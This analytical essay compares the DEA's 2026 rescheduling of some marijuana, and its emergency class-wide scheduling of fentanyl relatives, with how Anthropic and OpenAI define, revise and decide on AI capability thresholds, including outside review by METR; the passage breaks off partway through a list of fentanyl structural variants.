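Marijuana ranked at or near the bottom on many of these measures, while heroin, cocaine and oxycodone were usually at the top. The data covered people using very strong products as well as weak ones, according to the summary in the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the rule that later moved some marijuana to Schedule III. In a 2022 national survey, 30% of people who used marijuana nonmedically did so on 20 or more days a month, though half used it on fewer than five. HHS found that marijuana withdrawal was about as severe as tobacco withdrawal and milder than alcohol withdrawal, which can be fatal.

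HHS acknowledged that the drugs' ranking by harm in its comparison did not consistently match their schedules and changed from one database to another. It attributed this to differences in how the drugs act, who abuses them and how many people do. It then relied on the evidence as a whole and recommended Schedule III.

The comparison is good evidence that marijuana causes less acute harm than heroin or oxycodone, but much weaker evidence that it belongs in Schedule III. If harm does not track the schedules, a low harm ranking cannot show which schedule fits. Marijuana ranks near the bottom of a list that includes Schedule IV medicines, so it could arguably be placed in Schedule IV too. Many of the measures capture sudden harm, such as poisoning, and could miss damage that builds up over years.

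### The Justice Department's opinion on the old test

HHS had applied a test for medical use that conflicted with DEA's. Attorney General Merrick Garland asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose legal opinions executive agencies normally treat as binding, about the conflict. OLC answered on 11 April 2024.

DEA accepted only FDA approval or a pass on the five-part test as evidence of medical use. OLC concluded that this approach was too narrow to be lawful because it found no basis in the CSA for ruling out other evidence. In OLC's view, a drug that passed HHS's two-part test had an accepted medical use even if it failed DEA's test.

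Early drafts of the CSA gave the Attorney General sole power to schedule drugs, but the version Congress passed made HHS's scientific and medical recommendations binding. OLC decided that they bind DEA only until it opens formal rulemaking. After that, DEA must still give them "significant deference" but can weigh them against whatever emerges at the hearing.

In 2016, DEA had used this part of the law to present its refusals as required, since HHS had found no medical use. Now HHS had found one, and DEA could not reject the proposal at the start by disputing the science.

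Finally, OLC concluded that placing marijuana in Schedule III would also satisfy the Single Convention, because that schedule's ordinary controls met most of the treaty's requirements and DEA could write regulations to cover the rest. This removed an obstacle dating from 1977, when the D.C. Circuit ruled that the treaty allowed only Schedules I and II.

### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 rule

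Garland signed the proposed rule himself in May 2024. It would have moved all marijuana to Schedule III, and it drew more than 43,500 public comments. DEA scheduled a hearing, but the administrative law judge suspended it in January 2025 while several participants appealed one of his rulings, and it never resumed. These participants supported rescheduling, and they wanted DEA removed as the proposal's official advocate because they believed the agency opposed it.

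On 18 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to finish rescheduling marijuana quickly. Its stated purpose was medical research. Four months later, he complained publicly that officials were "slow-walking" it. On 23 April 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced a final rule, signed by Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, which took effect when it was published five days later. Blanche also cancelled the stalled hearing and scheduled a new one for the end of June on whether to reschedule the rest of the plant.

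The April rule bypassed the stalled process. If a treaty requires the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General can put it in whichever schedule he thinks most appropriate for meeting that obligation. He doesn't have to make the usual findings, consult HHS or hold a hearing. Blanche wrote that more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty and that he had picked the one closest to HHS's findings.

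This was an odd use of the power, which Congress wrote for cases where a treaty requires control. Blanche used it to loosen control of a drug already in the strictest schedule. The title of Reason's *Medical marijuana rescheduling is legally puzzling but a 'huge win'* (2026) is a fair summary. The government relied on a 1972 OLC opinion that the power extends beyond drugs newly added to a treaty. It also had a precedent from 2018, when DEA used the same power to put certain medicines containing cannabidiol in Schedule V. But FDA had approved those medicines, unlike the marijuana sold in state dispensaries.

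The D.C. Circuit's 1977 ruling posed another difficulty, because it said DEA must still consult HHS when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty. Blanche answered that HHS had already sent its evaluation in 2023. His summary of that evaluation covers abuse and dependence but omits the finding on medical use, which was the most disputed part.

### One plant in two schedules

The treaty power also explains why Blanche moved only some marijuana. The Single Convention requires members to limit cannabis to medical and scientific purposes, so he rescheduled only FDA-approved products and marijuana covered by a state medical licence, and left the rest in Schedule I.

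| Form of cannabis | Status under the April 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Marijuana covered by a state medical licence | Schedule III |
| An FDA-approved product containing marijuana | Schedule III |
| Marijuana for recreational sale, even where a state allows it | Schedule I |
| Bulk marijuana without a state medical licence | Schedule I |
| THC that can only be made synthetically, such as delta-10 | Schedule I |
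| Hemp, which has very little THC, the main intoxicant | Not a controlled drug |

The second row may not cover any products yet. The Congressional Research Service reads it as applying to products that FDA may approve in the future, because the rule leaves existing cannabis-related medicines in their current schedules. Nearly all the marijuana that has changed schedule so far therefore lacks FDA approval.

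Two jars of marijuana flower from the same crop can therefore be in different schedules. A jar held by a state-licensed medical dispensary is in Schedule III, while one held by a recreational shop is in Schedule I, even though their chemistry, potential for abuse and effect on a patient are identical. The CSA already put different preparations of one drug, such as codeine, in different schedules, but it did so by strength rather than by the seller's licence.

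The line has large consequences for businesses. Federal tax law bars anyone who traffics in Schedule I or II drugs from deducting ordinary business expenses, but that rule no longer applies to medical licensees. They must register with DEA, which costs a dispensary $888 for three years and a manufacturer $3,699 a year. The treaty requires governments to buy the whole cannabis harvest, so DEA is to buy growers' crops at a nominal price and sell them back.

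Patients can use a doctor's certificate issued under state law instead of an ordinary prescription, as long as it includes the required details. Scientists can now get marijuana from state-licensed suppliers without risking their own registration. This removes part of the supply problem that petitioners had complained about for decades, although special registration rules for marijuana research remain.

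Medical marijuana sales are still not fully legal. The Congressional Research Service notes that selling an unapproved drug across state lines remains an offence under a separate law, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The mandatory minimum sentences for large quantities of marijuana also did not change, because Congress tied them to the drug by name rather than to its schedule.

State marijuana markets soon had trouble fitting rules designed for medicines. DEA set a deadline of 29 November 2026 affecting state-licensed medical businesses that were applying for registration. In an opinion piece two days later, *DEA's Medical Cannabis Rules Are Working As Intended*, Jackson (2026) argued that each rule then disrupting state markets made sense for a pharmaceutical drug, and that cannabis is not one. He concluded that cannabis does not belong in Schedule III. Some opponents of rescheduling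 agree with that conclusion for the opposite reason, because they want marijuana kept in Schedule I.

### The hearing of June and July 2026

The new hearing opened on 29 June before Derek Julius, DEA's chief administrative law judge. The government argued for moving all marijuana to Schedule III. DEA admitted only opponents as outside participants, including the doctor Kenneth Finn, DUID Victim Voices (a group concerned with drugged driving), and the National Drug and Alcohol Screening Association. NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026) records that DEA turned away reform groups, including NORML itself, whose 1972 petition had begun the dispute.

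DEA's regulations define an interested person as someone a proposed rule would harm, which fits opponents better than supporters. Still, the selection left no outside party to defend the proposal or to argue that Schedule III was too strict, so the case for change rested with DEA, which had opposed it for half a century.

The government's own witnesses gave evidence that helped opponents of rescheduling. *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), from The Drug Report, a news site that opposes rescheduling, briefly describes their testimony. The FDA official in charge of the marijuana review conceded that the agency had replaced the five-part test with a less demanding one. A DEA pharmacologist then told the hearing that marijuana met none of her agency's scientific criteria for medical use.

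In August the government filed a 50-page closing brief that mentioned the pharmacologist once. The opponents' brief cited her 25 times, according to Hasse (2026) in *Marijuana Rescheduling*. In much of its brief, the government attacked the credibility of the opponents' witnesses, but it also quoted several of them in support of marijuana's medical uses.

Her testimony embarrassed DEA but added little to the evidence. DEA had said in 2016 that marijuana failed all five parts of the test, and nobody at the hearing needed to prove that it now passed them. The parties disagreed about whether the five parts were the right standard, and DEA tried to keep that question out of the hearing. According to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*, a DEA lawyer told Julius that opponents could not use the hearing to challenge HHS's adoption of the new standard. If that is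 correct, a hearing called to decide whether marijuana meets the criteria for Schedule III could not examine the change in standard that had made it eligible.

### GAO's review of how the agencies schedule drugs

Julius was still preparing his recommendation when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of drug scheduling on 23 September 2026. The review covered 208 substances on which DEA acted between 2020 and 2025. The law required DEA to ask HHS to evaluate 95 of them, and DEA did so every time. DEA had published final decisions on 84, all of which matched HHS's recommendation, according to *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post about the review.

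HHS's scientific advice binds DEA at first and carries heavy weight afterwards, so the law comes close to requiring the two agencies to agree. Their perfect record of agreement therefore mainly indicates that HHS's evaluation settles the outcome in ordinary cases, which makes HHS's choice of test very important. The other 113 substances, more than half the total, went through procedures that did not require an HHS evaluation.

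GAO criticized the agencies for how little they had written down. DEA had no policies or procedures for evaluating or scheduling a substance. Its officials replied that the statute is clear and that their scientists are well qualified. FDA had no written procedures for its evaluations either, and its staff learned the eight-factor analysis from one another. FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse about consulting on scheduling was more than forty years old and referred to offices that no longer existed.

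FDA officials also told the auditors that the agency had never defined "potential for abuse" and relied on professional judgement. They said this caused real difficulty when a substance did not closely resemble one already in the schedules. Their example was xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. DEA waited three years for the evaluation it requested, and by spring 2026 DEA had still not finished its own review. Bureaucracy Times does not say how much of that delay came from the missing definition, so the case is better evidence that the process is slow than that a definition would speed it up.

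GAO warned that these gaps could make future decisions inconsistent, and the agencies accepted its recommendations. As Hasse (2026) points out in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, GAO made no finding about marijuana. Opponents of rescheduling used the report anyway, because FDA officials had told the auditors that the older ways of showing medical use remained available alongside the two-part test. The officials had called the new test "an additional framework" and described FDA approval as the simplest route.

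The Drug Report read too much into this by treating it as an admission that the test "was never the standard". A drug can still qualify under a test that is additional to the older ones, as OLC had said in 2024. It is more damaging that FDA had no written procedure for when its staff should use the additional framework and when they should insist on the older ones, so an outsider could not tell in advance which standard a drug would face.

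Three opponents asked Julius to reopen the hearing for testimony on the GAO review. He suspended the proceedings on 29 September while he considered the request. In October he refused it but let the parties file more briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). The parties filed their final briefs by 6 November. DEA maintained in its brief that the review did not undermine the proposal, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). No recommendation from Julius had become public by early December. His recommendation will not bind the government, just as Judge Young's recommendations on MDMA and marijuana did not.

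### Was the old test too narrow or the new one too loose?

Supporters of the change can say that DEA's test was wrong from the start and that HHS corrected it. Congress wrote "accepted", not "approved" or "proven", yet DEA demanded much of the same evidence that FDA approval requires. DEA kept marijuana in Schedule I on that basis for three decades while most states built medical programmes.

Opponents believe officials chose the result first and then devised a test to reach it. A president asked for a review, and during that review HHS created a new standard for a drug that would have failed the existing one. The first part of the new standard suits marijuana unusually well, since few other Schedule I drugs have millions of patients in state programmes. Two years later another president ordered officials to hurry, and the Justice Department used a power that let it skip the required findings.

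The opponents' account of the timing is hard to dispute, but it is a weak argument about the law. Officials can have a political reason to re-examine a rule and still be right that the rule was unlawful, and DEA's earlier refusals reflected a policy too. The opponents' best precedent is the D.C. Circuit's 1994 ruling upholding the five-part test, but that ruling relied on a kind of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court ended in June 2024, two months after OLC's opinion.

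A court that took up the question now would have to decide for itself what "currently accepted medical use" means, without deferring to DEA's old test or HHS's new one. The statute's wording seems to favour the supporters' view that FDA-style trials are not necessary. It is less clear on whether HHS's substitute is enough, because the ordinary meaning of "accepted" does not specify how many doctors or what quality of study is required.

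Because Blanche relied on the treaty power, judges could uphold or strike down the April rule without deciding what counts as medical use. A final rule rescheduling all marijuana through the ordinary process would be harder to defend without settling that question.

### Psilocybin as the next candidate

The charge that the two-part test was built for marijuana would be much weaker if HHS applied the test to other drugs on the same terms. Psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, is the most likely candidate. Sunil Aggarwal, a palliative care doctor in Seattle, petitioned in 2022 to move it to Schedule II so he could treat dying patients with it. DEA refused that year, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back in 2023 for a better explanation, and in 2025 DEA passed the petition to HHS for evaluation.

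Psilocybin's evidence is almost the reverse of marijuana's. Companies have tested standardised doses in controlled trials, so it should do well on scientific support, but few licensed professionals have used it to treat patients under state programmes. Oregon, the first state to license psilocybin services, does not require the people who supervise sessions to have medical training or their clients to have a diagnosis. Psilocybin could therefore fail the first part of the new test, and HHS would not go on to the second part, scientific support. FDA approval of a psilocybin medicine may be the easier way out of Schedule I.

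## Anthropic and OpenAI: who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

HHS improved marijuana's prospects by replacing the test for medical use, but the new test had to clear DEA and the Justice Department's lawyers, and a court may still review it. Anthropic and OpenAI face no such obstacles when they revise a capability threshold. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025.

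### The wording of the thresholds

Both companies have thresholds for help with biological weapons and for AI-accelerated research. AI-accelerated research is a concern because AI could do so much of the work of building the next model that capabilities grow faster than people can test or control them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up the company's work.

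| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significant help to people with "basic technical backgrounds" in making or obtaining a weapon; a second threshold covers novel weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making a known threat. Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat without human involvement |
| AI research | A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI | High: as useful to every researcher as a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research, shown for example by a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

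The quotation in Anthropic's column comes from its 2025 policy, and OpenAI's column follows the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation when it published a separate document in May 2026 on complying with Californian and EU law.

"Significant" and "meaningful" have no unit, so the biological thresholds depend on judgement, much as "potential for abuse" does. The research thresholds contain numbers, but someone still has to choose the baseline. To find out whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic must estimate how fast progress would have been without it.

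The two companies also set different thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI doubled the rate at which a company's models improve, that would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers cybersecurity. OpenAI says it lists a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the thresholds testable, but it could exclude a serious danger that nobody has worked out how to test for.

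### Who decides, and who may object

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the report showed that the model was safely below the threshold. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

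In April 2026, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the reviewers the company selects now need the trust's approval, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. Employees can report suspected breaches and, since early 2026, ask about them informally.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the test results and can conclude that a model has reached a threshold. It recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release the model. A committee of the board oversees the process.

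Everyone with a formal role therefore works for the company, sits on its board or trust, or was invited by it. Outsiders have no right to petition for a model to be reclassified, to have a hearing, or to receive a reasoned answer.

### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not concluded that the model crossed the biological weapons threshold. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required the stronger safeguards before release unless a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

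In one of the tests, people without expertise drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Plans written with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those written without it. The scores are an indirect measure, because a good plan is much less than a working weapon, and Anthropic did not treat them as proof. But the company could no longer rule out the danger as it had for earlier models, so it turned on the safeguards, which included filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model.

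Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it would soon have to meet, making compliance easier. The standard had previously excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. It may have been justified, since a skilled employee with access to the model is very hard to stop, but no outsider could demand an explanation.

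OpenAI gave more warning. In June 2025, its executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology (Fortune, 2025). The company acknowledged in a post about the danger that an attacker would still need a laboratory and sensitive materials. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm and was applying the safeguards as a precaution. Its tests included questions about planning a biological attack and fixing failed laboratory procedures.

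OpenAI used similar reasoning about cyberattacks in 2026. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and after testing a more capable model, it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for that model.

These decisions show that a company will sometimes take precautions when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the first two required fairly little sacrifice. Both products still went on sale with safeguards, and most customers had no reason to ask the questions that the filters block. Having to withhold a product would be a harder test of a company's willingness to act under uncertainty.

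### How Anthropic's research threshold changed

Anthropic's AI research threshold has changed more than its biological one. In October 2024 it covered models that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In March 2025 Anthropic split these into separate thresholds, with stricter safeguards for the second.

The lower threshold soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but conceded that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Models had by then mastered most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the finding rested largely on a survey of 16 employees. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined the survey in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

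METR (2026) found the survey unconvincing because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence.

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current threshold has two routes, set out in the table above, and neither is the automation of entry-level work. Anthropic dropped that test soon after it had trouble showing that its best model fell below it. It also began to publish regular risk reports on all its deployed models, whichever thresholds they had crossed. This is arguably better than debating what counts as an entry-level researcher, but Anthropic alone decided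 to replace one with the other.

The rewrite also weakened some of Anthropic's promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company now recommends to the whole industry certain measures it had committed to taking on its own. One recommendation is that developers whose models pass certain thresholds should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic kept some unconditional commitments, including one to apply at least ASL-3 protections to models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

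Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this had not yet happened. An employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments and had specifically warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar ones. The post also conceded that readers could easily have thought the old policy was binding. That concession matters because people can rely much less on a commitment if the company that made it can withdraw it.

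In April 2026 Anthropic edited the wording of its threshold, which referred to compressing two years of AI progress between 2018 and 2024 into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities, and described the edit as a clarification.

The two readings differ greatly, and a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, treats AI capability as the product of training compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve at more than twice their old rate, perhaps two and a half to three times, to double the overall rate of progress. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

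Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows only with the square root of labour, so

required labour speed-up ≈ (2 to 3)² ≈ 4 to 9.

New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that researchers must now be working about ten times faster. Anthropic employees put the figure at about 12 in an informal poll. Neither number is precise, but both are far above two. If the threshold had meant doubling productivity, Anthropic would probably have crossed it well before anyone was arguing about the pace of progress.

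By July 2026 the baseline had changed too. Under version 3.4, Anthropic compares current progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI was contributing much. A fixed historical period would have been easier for outsiders to check, but the newer baseline fits the question better because it is meant to isolate what AI has added.

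### METR's assessment in November 2026

Anthropic let METR investigate its research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

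Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. The index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, possibly because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability.

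METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Hiring may have been one of them, since a researcher quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) thought it was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

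METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so readers can't check much of the assessment. The redactions include estimates of progress in training methods, details of the bottlenecks that might slow research, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it withheld this material because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

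The explanation is plausible, and it is also a safety argument, since a race between developers is part of the danger. But it would justify withholding almost any evidence about this threshold, because the best proof that research has sped up is often a description of how. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary for getting a report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

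METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed for the work. It disclosed other pressures on its independence. One team member turned down a job Anthropic had offered during the period, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

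### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

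METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Nothing in the report was plainly false, since the estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of two. But someone who read "not yet" would not have guessed how close the estimate was, or that Anthropic itself thought the threshold might have been crossed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

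### The November decision

Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had to describe the risks to investors. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

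In a report published the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic's policy lets the company rely on expectation, since it meets the threshold if it will "observe or expect" a doubling. Its 2025 policy had similar wording, so Anthropic did not add this option to suit a particular decision. Including expectation makes sense because test scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waits for a clear trend will apply its safeguards late.

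A forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts were among the evidence it redacted from METR's report. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom two days after the filing.

Cotra thinks observed progress had already crossed the threshold. The public evidence reasonably supports her view but does not settle it. The confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could be below two. The policy compares the speed-up with the fastest earlier pace, but Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. The policy also requires AI to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, but METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration were largely redacted.

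Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy calls for closer records of critical development work and for using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". A drug's new schedule, by contrast, has legal consequences from the day the rule takes effect, and people can look them up in advance. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so the company had not rewritten the threshold in the weeks after meeting it.

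### Where the burden of proof lies

The DEA kept marijuana in Schedule I as long as nobody could prove, to its standard, that the drug worked. The stricter class was the default, and anyone who wanted a change had to supply the evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the same default. The company applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it had to show that a model was well below the threshold to avoid them.

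Anthropic seems to have treated doubt differently in August 2026. It thought it plausible that AI had doubled the pace of its research, yet it told the public that the threshold had not been met. It could not have said this if it still had to rule out that the threshold had been crossed, so it had apparently begun asking whether a crossing was more likely than not. No one announced a change in the standard of proof, and the change may not have been deliberate, since "observe or expect" can be read either way. But when the threshold is a doubling and the estimate is 1.97, the two standards give different answers, so the choice of standard matters more than measuring more precisely.

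The drug cases also show a problem with strict defaults. DEA could demand large trials for decades with little harm to itself, while patients and researchers bore the consequences, so it had little reason to find the evidence for loosening controls sufficient. An AI developer is in the opposite position. Its own caution delays its work and loses it sales, so it has little reason to find the evidence for tightening safeguards sufficient. Requiring safeguards unless a danger has been ruled out would therefore make more sense for AI companies than a strict default did for DEA, provided that someone other than the company judges whether the danger has been ruled out.

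### When the body that applies a test can rewrite it

DEA and HHS each redefined medical use while handling cases that depended on the definition. Anthropic has revised its thresholds in similar circumstances. Besides the changes of May 2025 and February 2026, it extended the promised interval between model tests from three months to six in October 2024. It had finished one round three days late, and it explained that rushing made the tests worse.

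Each of these revisions had a sensible reason, as did some of DEA's. But an outsider can't easily tell a correction from an accommodation when the same people apply the rule and change it. In the marijuana case, judges at least made DEA explain itself, and it dropped three conditions that no Schedule I drug could have met. OLC later rejected DEA's whole approach as too narrow. These checks took decades.

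Unlike DEA, Anthropic logs every revision, usually publishes a marked-up copy showing the changes, and disclosed the missed deadline itself. It can also fix a bad test in weeks. The best argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that AI changes too quickly for a process in which a petition takes nine years. That argument supports fast revision, but it doesn't require that the company alone approve the revision. When Anthropic adopts a new threshold, it could, for instance, keep the old one in force for any model already being tested.

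### Objecting from outside

Someone who believes that Anthropic or OpenAI has missed that a model crossed a threshold can publish an argument, as Cotra did, or ask Congress to act, but neither company has to answer. The marijuana petitioners usually lost, but DEA had to give reasons, and the next challenge drew on those reasons.

Outside reviewers have had more influence, but on terms the companies set. When METR reviewed another part of the August report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It did not use the veto or redact anything. For the November assessment, METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, which is how the public learned that so much was missing.

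Jurkovic and colleagues took on their review before Anthropic announced fuller access for independent evaluators, and they expected future reviews to have different terms.

A permanent outside auditor could make such reviews routine, though its influence would depend on what it could see and publish. An auditor who had read both versions of the August report could have told Anthropic to correct the public one before it appeared. Instead, METR pointed out the difference in November. The auditor could also record which standard of proof a company used for each model and object if the standard changed without notice. An auditor restricted to internal controls might do neither, and could confirm that a company had followed its policy without asking whether the policy was sound.

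When GAO reviewed drug scheduling, it could not move a drug to another schedule, but it worked for Congress and did not need the agencies' approval to report that they lacked written procedures. By contrast, an AI company that chose its own auditor could replace the auditor after an unwelcome finding, unless the company had accepted rules that protect auditors who report bad news.

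## Fentanyl-related substances and kratom: emergency control and control of a whole class

Marijuana stayed in Schedule I during the years DEA spent on each petition, but a new drug is legal until it is scheduled, so a slow procedure leaves it on sale. In 1984 Congress gave DEA the power to put a drug in Schedule I first and finish the scientific work afterwards. DEA used this power in 2018 on a class of fentanyl relatives so large that nobody can study all of it, and Congress later made that ban permanent. DEA had also tried to use it on kratom, a plant product, in 2016, but gave up after about six weeks.

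### Temporary scheduling

To schedule a drug temporarily, DEA must find that doing so is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers only three of the usual eight factors: the history and present pattern of abuse; how widespread, long-lasting and serious the abuse is; and the risk to public health. DEA must give HHS and the public 30 days' notice and consider any comments from HHS, but it needs no HHS evaluation, holds no hearing and does not have to assess whether the drug has a medical use.

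Every emergency order places a substance in Schedule I, because the CSA does not allow DEA to use a less restrictive schedule in an emergency. An order lasts up to two years, and DEA can extend it by a year if it has begun proceedings to schedule the substance permanently. Before 2012, the limits were one year and a six-month extension.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the CSA also bars judicial review of these orders. The Supreme Court accepted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can still challenge an order when prosecuted under it, but that is little help to a researcher or shopkeeper who wants to challenge an order before risking arrest.

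The time limit is therefore the main protection against mistakes, and it has worked at least once. In 1985 DEA temporarily scheduled benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, two chemicals related to fentanyl. Federal control lapsed in 1986, and DEA later described both as "essentially inactive, with no evidence of abuse potential". Some states continued to control them.

### Why DEA stopped naming molecules

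Fentanyl is a Schedule II medicine. A chemist can alter its molecule at several points and may get another strong opioid, which the law treats as a new substance until DEA lists it. Forensic laboratories are slow to identify new drugs. According to GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026), a new street drug can become established within a year, and scientists usually can't confirm what it is without a reference sample, which may not exist yet. When DEA publishes a notice, suppliers also learn from it which molecule to stop making.

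The CSA already partly addressed this by treating some close relatives of Schedule I and II drugs as Schedule I drugs if they are meant for human consumption. But prosecutors have to prove the resemblance case by case, and defence experts can dispute it. So DEA kept issuing temporary orders, which covered 17 fentanyl relatives by February 2018, according to *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* in Filter, a magazine critical of drug prohibition.

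### How the 2018 order defined the class

On 6 February 2018 DEA described a family of molecules instead. A "fentanyl-related substance" is one that DEA has not listed separately, that FDA has not approved, and that differs from fentanyl by at least one of five kinds of change:

1. a different single ring at the end of the phenethyl group, which is a ring on a chain of two carbon atoms;
2. certain small additions to the phenethyl group, such as a fluorine atom;
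3. certain small additions to the piperidine ring at the centre of the molecule;
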